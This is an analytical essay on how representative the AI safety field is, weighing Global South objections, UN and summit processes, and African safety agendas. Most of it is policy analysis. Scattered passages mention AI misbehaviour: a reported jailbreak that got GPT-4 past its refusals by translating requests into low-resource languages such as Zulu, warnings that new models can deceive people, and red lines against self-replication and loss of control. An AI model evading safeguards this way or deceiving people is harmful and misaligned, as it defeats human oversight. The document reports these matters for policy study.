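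Everyone in these samples chose to reply. Women make up about 22 percent of the AI field, but were 61 percent of the respondents in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) and 10 percent of those in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. With errors that large, a gap of a few points between safety researchers and their colleagues means little. Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey of effective altruists, says nobody knows the movement's true make-up, and suspects that less committed members are less likely to respond.

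AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers live in much the same places. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people from both fields, recruited mainly through an international conference. Forty-seven percent were in North America and 44 percent in Europe, so about eight people were elsewhere.

### Whether a narrow group has defined the danger

The most careful version of the critics' case came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at Oxford and Cambridge, then two of the main centres for the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they examined the field's methods and concluded that they were not yet fit for purpose.

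They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value, and human extinction is only one way to lose it. How much value there is to lose depends on ethical views that most people do not hold:

- Utilitarianism judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce.
- Transhumanism hopes that technology will carry people beyond their present biology.
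- Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

If humanity lived on for a million years in peaceful farming villages and never built another computer, someone who expects our descendants to settle the galaxy would call this an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of the possible future would be lost. A farmer might call it a good outcome. An experiment couldn't settle their disagreement, and Cremer and Kemp object that researchers who speak of humanity as a whole have in effect sided with the person who sees a catastrophe.

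As a remedy, they propose that scientists estimate how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, and that the question of which futures are worth having be studied separately. They also want a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

In a blog post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how colleagues received the paper. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She says that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear of offending funders, and that the reviewers who identified most with effective altruism were the most hostile. Others thanked her in private but would not criticise the field under their own names. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold the paper against her, and one offered money for more such criticism. Cremer does not name the people who tried to stop publication, so readers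 cannot check this claim.

One reader of the post complained that Cremer and Kemp asserted more than they argued and never explained how future generations could take part in a democratic decision. Cremer and Kemp had suggested that a future without industry might be acceptable, and another reader replied that almost half of all children would die in it. That is a good reply to the farmer, because he doesn't want his children to die either. Cremer and Kemp also asked why the field preferred to speed up some technologies and slow down others when it could simply call for bans. One reader thought this "egregious", but it has aged well, since four years later many of the field's leading figures signed a call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

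Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until 2020, and Émile Torres make a harsher charge. They trace both the ambition to build human-level AI and the fear of it to a family of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism, and they connect those movements with eugenics. Bo and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres among scholars who think these ties have made AI safety ideologically uniform and kept outsiders out. An idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true, but they may be better evidence about which assumptions nobody in the group thinks to question.

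The philosopher Alice Crary objects mainly to longtermists' method. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she says that her objections are "not at base" about white men at an elite university having founded the tradition. She thinks longtermists go wrong by adding up wellbeing from no particular point of view. If one village loses a third of its income to drought and another loses the same amount because a company has seized its land, the totals are equal, but only someone who knows the history can see that the second village is owed something. Crary believes that longtermists' calculations therefore miss injustice, and that their focus on extinction makes climate deaths among poor and Indigenous people look less urgent than they are.

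In a 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary applied this to AI. She argued that people who worry about AI safety tend to treat building human-level AI as more important than justice, and often work to block other kinds of regulation. This is a fair complaint about some company heads and philosophers, but it fits the people who want to ban superintelligence much less well. She mentions only one of them, Yudkowsky, as an extreme case.

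### Whether the critics' own backgrounds count

Advocates often answer that an argument does not become false because of who makes it. Crary would agree, at least about her own objections. Background is also a poor guide to what people conclude. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls technology "the glory of human ambition". Both belong to the Californian technology world, but they disagree about almost every question that matters here.

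Another answer is that the critics are Western academics too. Crary divides her time between New York, Oxford and Berlin, and Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, made her career in the United States. This is a reason not to treat the critics as speaking for everyone the advocates leave out, but it doesn't make the advocates more representative.

### Unions, churches and both parties

The advocates' strongest reply is that they have already widened their coalition. The front page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of 42 organisations. They include teachers' and actors' unions, a body of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America are both there, as are several groups of parents and campaigners for children's online safety. Only about half a dozen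 of the 42 exist mainly to warn of disaster from advanced AI.

This is a real change from a movement in which four of 125 researchers sampled were conservatives. The newcomers also seem to have affected what the movement asks for, since the declaration covers children's safety and legal liability, which parents and unions had campaigned on for years.

The list is much less impressive as a sample of humanity, because nearly all the organisations are American. Their officials signed the declaration, and a teacher who pays her union dues may never have heard of it. She can still vote against those officials, but not against the directors of a research institute.

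Advocates disagree about how far to go in this direction. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that advocates should build alliances around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because the people whom AI is already hurting will fight hardest. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that if a campaign covered everything, extinction would be dropped as soon as lawmakers began to bargain. He also thinks a clumsy popular movement could damage the credibility of the field's experts, which he sees as its greatest asset. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. This result could support McCoy's case for alliances, but also Leicht's fear that the allies would drop extinction.

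John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, suggests something in between. He wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to explain the danger in their own communities. They would probably be more persuasive than researchers from Berkeley, since people trust their neighbours. But Mansbridge values likeness because representatives who share people's experience notice things that others miss, and surrogates who deliver someone else's message can't act on what they notice. McCoy's alliances would give the newcomers some power over the message, though nurses and lorry drivers might rank extinction fourth among their concerns.

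### Evidence and priorities

A researcher in Dhaka who tests whether an AI system hides its goals should get the same result as one in Berkeley, so a more representative set of researchers would not change the answer.

The make-up of the field can still distort its evidence. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields was a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, so agreement among those who do is weaker evidence than it looks.

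Researchers with similar training may also share a blind spot. Bo and colleagues cite "explainable AI", a field that built tools to show people how a system had reached its answer, assuming this would help them judge it. When other researchers tested such tools on users, the explanations sometimes made people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers value studies of human beings less than other safety and ethics researchers do, and work less often with people from other disciplines. Including psychologists and well-informed sceptics would do more to correct these errors than a better balance of nationalities.

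In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge argues that when representatives and the people they represent have fairly similar interests, it is usually enough for the representatives to explain themselves. People share an interest in not being killed by a machine, so a Californian can speak for others on that as well as anyone. Advocates' similarity to the people they speak for matters more in deciding what to give up for safety, because people's interests diverge there.

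Suppose a committee is drafting exemptions from a pause on training larger AI models. Everyone thinks of medical research, but a member who grew up speaking Wolof also asks about translation, because current systems handle her language badly and a pause might keep them that way for years. Her colleagues may refuse the exemption because they think the risk is too great, but without her they might never have discussed it.

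## The Global South objection to how AI risks are ranked

The Wolof speaker on the committee had some agenda-setting power, the ability to influence which problems people discuss and rank first, before anyone makes a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that researchers who looked only at decisions missed much of how power works, because a person who can keep an issue out of a meeting doesn't have to win an argument about it.

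Many researchers and officials from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) object that people in a few rich countries settled what "AI risk" meant before asking anybody else. They rarely claim that anyone outvoted them.

Ranking a problem first has effects even if no government acts on it. Students write doctorates about it, foundations offer grants for it and engineers build tests for it. After a few years, researchers have plenty of evidence about that problem and little about others, and people can cite that evidence to justify the ranking. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, make this complaint about the priority given to superintelligence, arguing that a mostly Northern agenda determines which problems researchers study with limited money.

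The critics' claim that AI safety advocates set priorities seems doubtful if it means that governments had to obey the 2023 extinction statement. It is more plausible if setting priorities includes changing what other people study. AI companies, newspapers and AI ethics critics also set priorities in this sense.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo, a member of the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, gives the clearest recent version of the objection. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it on people. Model risks include deceiving humans, acting autonomously and helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks include discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge.

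Suppose a woman who sells vegetables for cash in Kisumu applies for a loan. The lender's software was trained on data from people with payslips and bank accounts, so it has no basis for assessing her and rejects her application. The software could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still reject her. Orembo's other examples are a digital identity programme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has described real cases of the last problem, in which systems translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

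Orembo also thinks that people writing safety rules in rich countries take other institutions for granted. A company's transparency report can protect people if journalists read it, regulators have the staff to follow it up and courts hear complaints. Where those institutions are weak, the same report may have no effect.

She accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns. But she calls some deployment risks "existential" because of the slow violence they cause, and Singh and Vale use the word similarly for autonomous weapons, lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste. These are not existential risks on the usual definition, since humanity would survive them. Stretching the word makes it easier to dismiss a complaint that is strong without it.

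The two categories also overlap, so the distinction describes where testers look better than it describes where harm comes from. A bad translation is a failure of both the model and the clinic that relied on it, and a model that can help hackers will do the most damage to hospitals with no security staff. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer dangerous requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, so a gap in language testing was also a gap in the safeguards against misuse.

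There is good evidence that few testers look at AI systems already in use in the South. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. One audit, which the client never released, covered a system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm but in practice detected poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation does such audits and would gain if funders paid for more, but their list is specific enough for others to check.

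### The 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which looked at how many of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN each of the 193 member states had taken part in. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had taken part in all seven, while 118 states had taken part in none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One was in Eastern Europe, and none were in the group of Western states.

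The figure was bound to be high because two of the seven initiatives came from the G7 and the G20, which most countries cannot join. The advisers left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every state supported. Only two of the seven, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, gave much space to catastrophic risk, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration. The figure is strong evidence that rich countries have dominated AI diplomacy, but weak evidence that AI safety advocates caused this.

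In 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration on trustworthy AI that contained no binding commitments, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

### What delegates said in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the training, computers and institutions that a country needs to use and regulate AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports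 that most other groups put safety first.

People who put "safety" first may have been thinking of chatbots and children, so that result may not support the advocates' claim. Orembo complains that the Dialogue never settled what the word meant. The official programme, in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), gives the safety theme the subtitle "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", and she says that delegates accordingly discussed how to make national rules fit together. This is ordinary agenda-setting, and the safety movement did not run the meeting, whose co-chairs were diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia.

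Scientists warned that the newest models can deceive people. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards, and one from South Africa demanded rules that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, the evidence about AI's risks is too.

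Southern governments and Southern campaigners did not ask for the same things. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, submitted a statement that never mentions human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The same article identifies access to AI as the theme that kept coming back. Campaigners went much further in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which holds that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They want:

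- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean the taking of cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water to build AI for others
- duties that weigh more heavily on some countries than on others, as in climate agreements
- action against corporate impunity
- fairer rules on data
- publicly owned computing power for the world

This list does not include extinction. But the campaigners' agenda also differs from the governments', so AI ethics critics who put rights first should be as careful as safety advocates about claiming the Global South's support.

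### Three different objections

The phrase "the Global South objection" often covers three separate complaints: that poorer countries are absent when others rank the risks, that their problems are ranked too low, and that safety rules would entrench the leading countries and hold back everyone else's development. Solving one would not necessarily solve the others.

Absence is the easiest to fix, at least on paper. The Dialogue's Geneva meeting partly addressed it by giving every government a seat, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027, and cannot bind anybody. The advocates' own open letters range from the fairly international call for AI red lines to the mostly American Pro-Human AI Declaration.

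Filling the seats would not necessarily change the ranking. Governments with seats in Geneva asked mostly for access and capacity, and some of them spend very little on preventing harm of any kind. Brazil plans to spend about 4.25 billion dollars on AI by 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than 0.5 percent of that will go to oversight. A Brazilian who lost her benefits because of a faulty welfare algorithm could fairly complain that her own government, as well as people in San Francisco, ranks her problem too low.

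The complaint about entrenchment has a prominent Chinese version. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh blame "export controls and technological blockades" by unnamed countries seeking strategic advantage for weakening cooperation on AI safety. They do not dismiss safety. Zeng runs a safety institute in Beijing, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge. They object to governments using technology controls to stay ahead, and they want the UN to have the central role instead.

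China has an interest in this argument. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China also has about 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 75 percent for the United States. The campaigners in Geneva said that Chinese and American corporations dominate AI.

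India made its point partly by calling its New Delhi summit the AI Impact Summit, where Britain had called the first of these big international summits, at Bletchley in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India has also long refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it lets five countries keep their bombs and forbids everyone else to build any. An AI treaty that let today's leaders keep their most powerful systems while stopping others from catching up would deserve the same objection. Other Indian criticism is that there is too little restraint. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Bangalore think tank Takshashila, concluded that every major power had chosen innovation over accountability in 2025.

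The entrenchment objection is much stronger against export controls than against what most advocates ask for. A worldwide pause on the largest training runs would mainly restrain the United States and China, which have about nine tenths of the largest machines. It could still lock in their lead, and if "largest" is vaguely defined, the pause might catch a modest African project in later years as computing gets cheaper. The campaigners' demand for unequal duties suggests a remedy. They want to borrow the climate rule that all countries share a responsibility but those that contributed most to the problem do more. For AI, the countries and companies with the most computing power could accept inspections and limits first, and pay for the access that others gave up.

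### Southern arguments for taking extreme risk seriously

Some researchers from the South think that their governments should worry more about advanced AI. Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge who coordinates the African research programme ILINA, wrote the fullest case with four co-authors, one of them the head of a Canadian programme on global AI risks. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, consider systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable work, which they thought might arrive in five to ten years. They argue that such systems would do particular damage in countries with existing weaknesses:

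- Countries that have grown by selling cheap labour would lose that advantage if companies automated the work and took it home.
- Wars, which are more common in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, would become more destructive.
- Rulers would have better tools for surveillance, with weaker courts and civil society to stop them.
- People who trust technology more and have had less schooling would be easier to manipulate.
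- Systems trained mostly on Western data would push other cultures aside.
- A system with the wrong goals might cause mass death, possibly extinction.

Only the last of these is the danger AI safety advocates are best known for. The other five are risks from deploying very powerful models, so the list does not fit neatly on either side of Orembo's distinction. Abungu and colleagues also give their own reasons for caring about extinction. They think it particularly unjust for people in the South to die from a technology that others built and mostly profited from, and they point out that many communities there have traditions of care for future generations.

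Abungu and colleagues' most practical argument is that a poor country can do little once such a system exists, because the data centres will be abroad and people can use private networks to get around national blocks. They therefore want governments to appoint expert groups and form coalitions to press the companies and Western states now. The argument is a good reason to start early, but the plan relies on influence that these countries mostly lack.

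Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), writing from Asia just before the Geneva meeting, reached a similar conclusion in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*. They ask the UN for a permanent group on catastrophic and existential risk, with members from every region and the power to commission its own technical assessments. They want governments and researchers from poorer countries to help define the risks instead of inheriting definitions from AI companies. They also ask for capacity-building and more attention to present harms.

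#### What African governments have put first

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to find out how African governments themselves rank the risks. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. They thought the collection too small and varied for statistical text analysis, so they read each document in full and scored its tone and its emphasis on development and safety.

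All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Safety scores varied far more and often differed between what a government published and what its leaders said in public. The table covers the governments for which Iluobe and Selvan scored both.

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
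| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the ten rows, safety featured less in what leaders said than in their own strategy. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber" worries him more than AI. South Africa is the only row where safety featured more in what leaders said than in the strategy.

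When governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks. They found very little about "structural" risks, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. The scores are their own judgements, they had to leave out some documents because of language, and official statements are a poor guide to what ministries do. They also point out that most African countries have no AI strategy, so they were studying the most engaged governments.

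Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury poor countries can put off until they are richer. They argue that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm, that decisions made now about infrastructure and standards will be hard to reverse, and that optimistic companies have helped shape what governments worry about. They conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial". This is fairly persuasive for present harms, since a loan system that wrongly rejects traders is also bad for growth. It is less persuasive for extreme risk, where a ministry would be assigning scarce staff to a danger it could not reduce alone.

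Advocates cannot say that African governments share their ranking, because the study found that those governments have barely mentioned extreme risk. But advocates need not accept that concern about extreme risk is foreign to Africa, since African researchers are among those complaining about the silence.

### Whether the two agendas compete

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, think that work on present harms and on long-term risks could inform each other in theory, but not while longtermists rank the risks. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. Once the calculation includes future people, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs anything that affects only the present, and violations of rights drop out because they have no obvious numerical value. The ranking looks neutral because nearly everyone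 agrees that extinction would be bad, but it favours one moral theory over others.

They also accuse longtermists of ignoring a slower route to disaster, in which rights abuses weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against any large threat. They admit that establishing this would require empirical research.

Counting only living people does not fully answer this objection, because extinction would still outweigh most other problems. Advocates would also have to treat some protections as not open to trade-offs, as Rubenstein's principle on basic interests does. The right to appeal when a machine stops someone's benefits could be one of them. Governments already budget roughly this way, since they don't close the courts to pay for pandemic vaccines, even if that would reduce expected deaths.

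There is little evidence that alignment research and audits of AI systems in the Global South actually compete for funding. Müller and Spielkamp mention that one American philanthropy has directed 336 million dollars to alignment research, far more than has been spent on auditing welfare systems in Latin America, but that does not show that the alignment money came at the expense of audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the lack of audits on the development banks and donors that pay for AI systems in the South without requiring independent checks.

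European Union law gives the critics some support. The AI Act puts duties on the most powerful models and on "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and welfare decisions, which are close to Orembo's examples. The duties on powerful models have applied since August 2025, but the Union has postponed those on high-risk uses by 16 months. However, the main pressure for delay came from companies and governments worried about cost and competitiveness, not from people worried about extinction, and it threatens both agendas more than they threaten each other.

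In the experiments described earlier, reading about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, but officials may not have time to work on both. On the second morning in Geneva, the sessions on safe AI and human rights ran at the same time, so a country that had sent one delegate had to choose between them.

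## Efforts to bring more countries into AI safety expertise

A country that sent one delegate to Geneva was in the room, but that does not mean anyone wrote down its views or acted on them. Three tests help in judging whether an expert body really includes people from a country:

- *Presence*: are they among its members?
- *Voice*: do they write its texts, chair its meetings or choose its questions?
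- *Effect*: do its conclusions differ because they took part?

Suppose a panel on AI safety appoints a statistician from Malawi. Her appointment gives Malawi presence. She has a voice if she drafts the chapter on testing. She has an effect if she persuades her colleagues that a medical chatbot should be tested in Chichewa before anyone calls it safe for Malawi. Organisers mostly publish figures on presence, which is easy to count. Effect is much harder to establish because nobody can see what the panel would have written without her.

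### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a regular report on the science of AI safety. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, only the countries Britain had invited to the summit, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, could each nominate an expert to advise him.

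The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nominees from 29 countries that together have more than half of the world's people. Only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are African. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, is not on the list.

The nominees had little say in the text. They gave "technical feedback only", and a team of 33 wrote it. None of the 33 lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Of those who list an employer, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, seems to work outside Europe and North America. Some of the writers may still know poorer countries well, since an employer's location doesn't show where a person is from. The 24 senior advisers include professors in Brazil, Chile and China, and the reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, but the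 writers decided which comments to accept.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, leaving the wider issues to a new UN panel. Bias and privacy are among the concerns African governments mention most, so the change moved the report further from their priorities, though it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that for the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

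Outsiders do not know what the nominees asked for, so they cannot tell whether the nominees persuaded anyone. The UN's climate science panel publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could check how often a suggestion from Kenya or Chile had changed the text.

### The UN's scientific panel

Anyone could apply to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the UN's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because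 it objected to the Russian member, who works for a state-owned bank.

This procedure gave the panel something much closer to a mandate than any AI safety advocate has, but it came from governments rather than the world's people. The panel's job is also narrow, since members assess evidence and may not prescribe policy. They serve in a personal capacity, so the Ugandan member does not speak for Uganda.

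The UN panel does very well at including people from many countries. Its 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and no country may have more than two members. Eight members are African, but according to the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, four of them are professors in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. Of the other four, two work at universities in Uganda and South Africa, one runs Microsoft's AI for Good laboratory in Kenya, and one heads a company that advises governments. Although only two panel members are American, eight hold posts at American universities.

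Panel members from poorer countries who work in rich ones may understand both, but they bring expertise to their home countries only if they keep working with people there. The Burkinabè member Tegawendé Bissyandé does this through a research centre he co-founded in Ouagadougou. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how talented researchers leave for companies in rich countries that offer higher salaries and better resources, which weakens AI research at home. A panel that recruits on merit will tend to find these researchers after they have left.

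The panel's members also have more say than Bengio's nominees do. The members elected their own co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and UN officials cannot review or veto their findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do, and it listed loss of control among the dangers. It also found that many developing countries depend on technologies "they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt", as the Emirati news agency WAM put it in *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI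 is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

The UN panel's report is some of the best evidence that concern about controlling AI is not confined to rich countries, since forty people from 37 countries signed it. The members' origins may not explain the report's breadth, because the General Assembly had already told the panel to study opportunities and impacts as well as risks. But poorer countries hold most of the Assembly's votes, so their governments influenced the report's scope before the scientists began writing.

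### Safety institutes and the Delhi summit

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test the newest advanced models, and these institutes work together in an international network. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and class only Kenya and Singapore as Southern. Singapore is richer than most of Europe, so Kenya is the only Southern member that is not wealthy. Unlike the other members, Kenya has no institute of its own and has sent its technology envoy, so it cannot contribute test results. The institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff. Nobody in the network is responsible for checking how systems already in use treat the people they score.

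A regional body might give poorer members more say. Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, in which Indonesia or Vietnam would not have to follow an agenda set in London. Whether it is also more effective will depend on whether its members can do their own testing or only compare policies.

India had the largest effect of any country in the Global South when it hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) called the summit the first opportunity for the Global South to lead on AI governance. As host, India chose the programme and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science and wider access to AI resources.

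Judged by its effect, the Delhi summit succeeded, but it gave less attention to extreme risk than the Bletchley summit had. Advocates who campaign for wider participation because it is fair, and who also hope it will win support for a ban on superintelligence, may have to choose between the two goals.

### Meetings of scientists

Some efforts bypass governments. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines, one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Chinese scientists signed as co-authors rather than only attending. The dialogues are strong evidence that fear of losing control of AI is not confined to California, but they do little for countries without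 leading laboratories or famous computer scientists.

In May 2026 Singapore's government hosted a conference on priorities for safety research, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of India's technology ministry, AI Safety Asia and the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab. Advocates also took part. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sat on the steering committee, and his institute's staff helped coordinate the writing.

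The fourteen members of that committee work in North America, China and Singapore, the places that already had the most expertise. The main change from the 2025 edition was a fourth area of research, on how societies can withstand AI failures and misuse. The contributors attribute this addition to the growing number of incidents, which would probably have led them to make it whoever was invited, so it may not reflect the concerns of countries with weak institutions.

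Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee. Two of the three lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the International AI Safety Report. So when these documents agree, that does not mean three groups of countries reached the same conclusion independently.

### An African agenda

African researchers have also written an agenda of their own. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, are 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. They make five proposals:

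1. African governments should base their AI policy on human rights, protecting first the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
2. Africa should have its own AI Safety Institute, which would test locally developed models and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign ones.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public how AI works and what can go wrong.
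4. An early-warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security for at least ten years, which could also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members.

Advocates of an institute point out that only 11 of the 41 African countries covered by the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8 percent) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The index's researchers looked for government policies, government actions and work by other organisations. Evidence of any one of these was enough to count, and only Kenya had all three.

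The test was easy to pass, which makes it worse that 30 countries showed no evidence at all. Part of Kenya's evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future strategy on AI safety. But the data end in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy and South Africa published a draft policy framework, so the share of countries with evidence is probably higher now. The figure also measures attention to the reliability and accuracy of AI systems, not how many governments have considered extreme risks.

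Africa's shortage of computers may be harder to fix than its lack of policies. The continent has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues point out that African groups therefore struggle to run the complex automated tests that other safety institutes rely on. An African institute that couldn't run these tests would have to accept foreign results without checking them.

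### Whether the programmes export a ready-made agenda

Critics suspect that these efforts teach people in poorer countries to repeat priorities that others have already chosen. Training programmes are the most open to this objection because someone has to choose what they teach. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa and similar groups in Latin America introduce students and young researchers to the field. Local AI safety groups in many countries start from reading lists published by BlueDot Impact, a London organisation. A student in Cape Town who works through such a list will learn a lot about deceptive models but perhaps nothing about welfare algorithms. A programme could train hundreds of people without changing anyone's mind about what is worth studying, so the number of graduates measures only participation.

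The African agenda gives the critics some support. Segun and colleagues call the 2025 International AI Safety Report the field's "gold standard" and sort Africa's risks into its three categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also want an AI safety institute, a model that began in Britain.

Segun and colleagues, however, filled the borrowed categories with very different contents. Under malicious use they describe altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and fraudsters in Ghana who fake the voices of relatives to steal mobile money. Under systemic risks they include electronic waste and lost call-centre work. Their treatment of "loss of control" is the most telling difference. Bengio's team uses the phrase for AI systems that slip out of human control, and lists it among malfunctions. Segun and colleagues, who hardly mention AI systems with goals of their own,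 put it under malicious use and worry that armed groups that already raid bases in Mali and Nigeria might capture weapons that use AI.

The African Union went further and used none of the borrowed categories. According to Okolo and Raji, its 2024 strategy divides AI's risks into environmental, system-level and structural ones, plus risks to African values, such as the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity.

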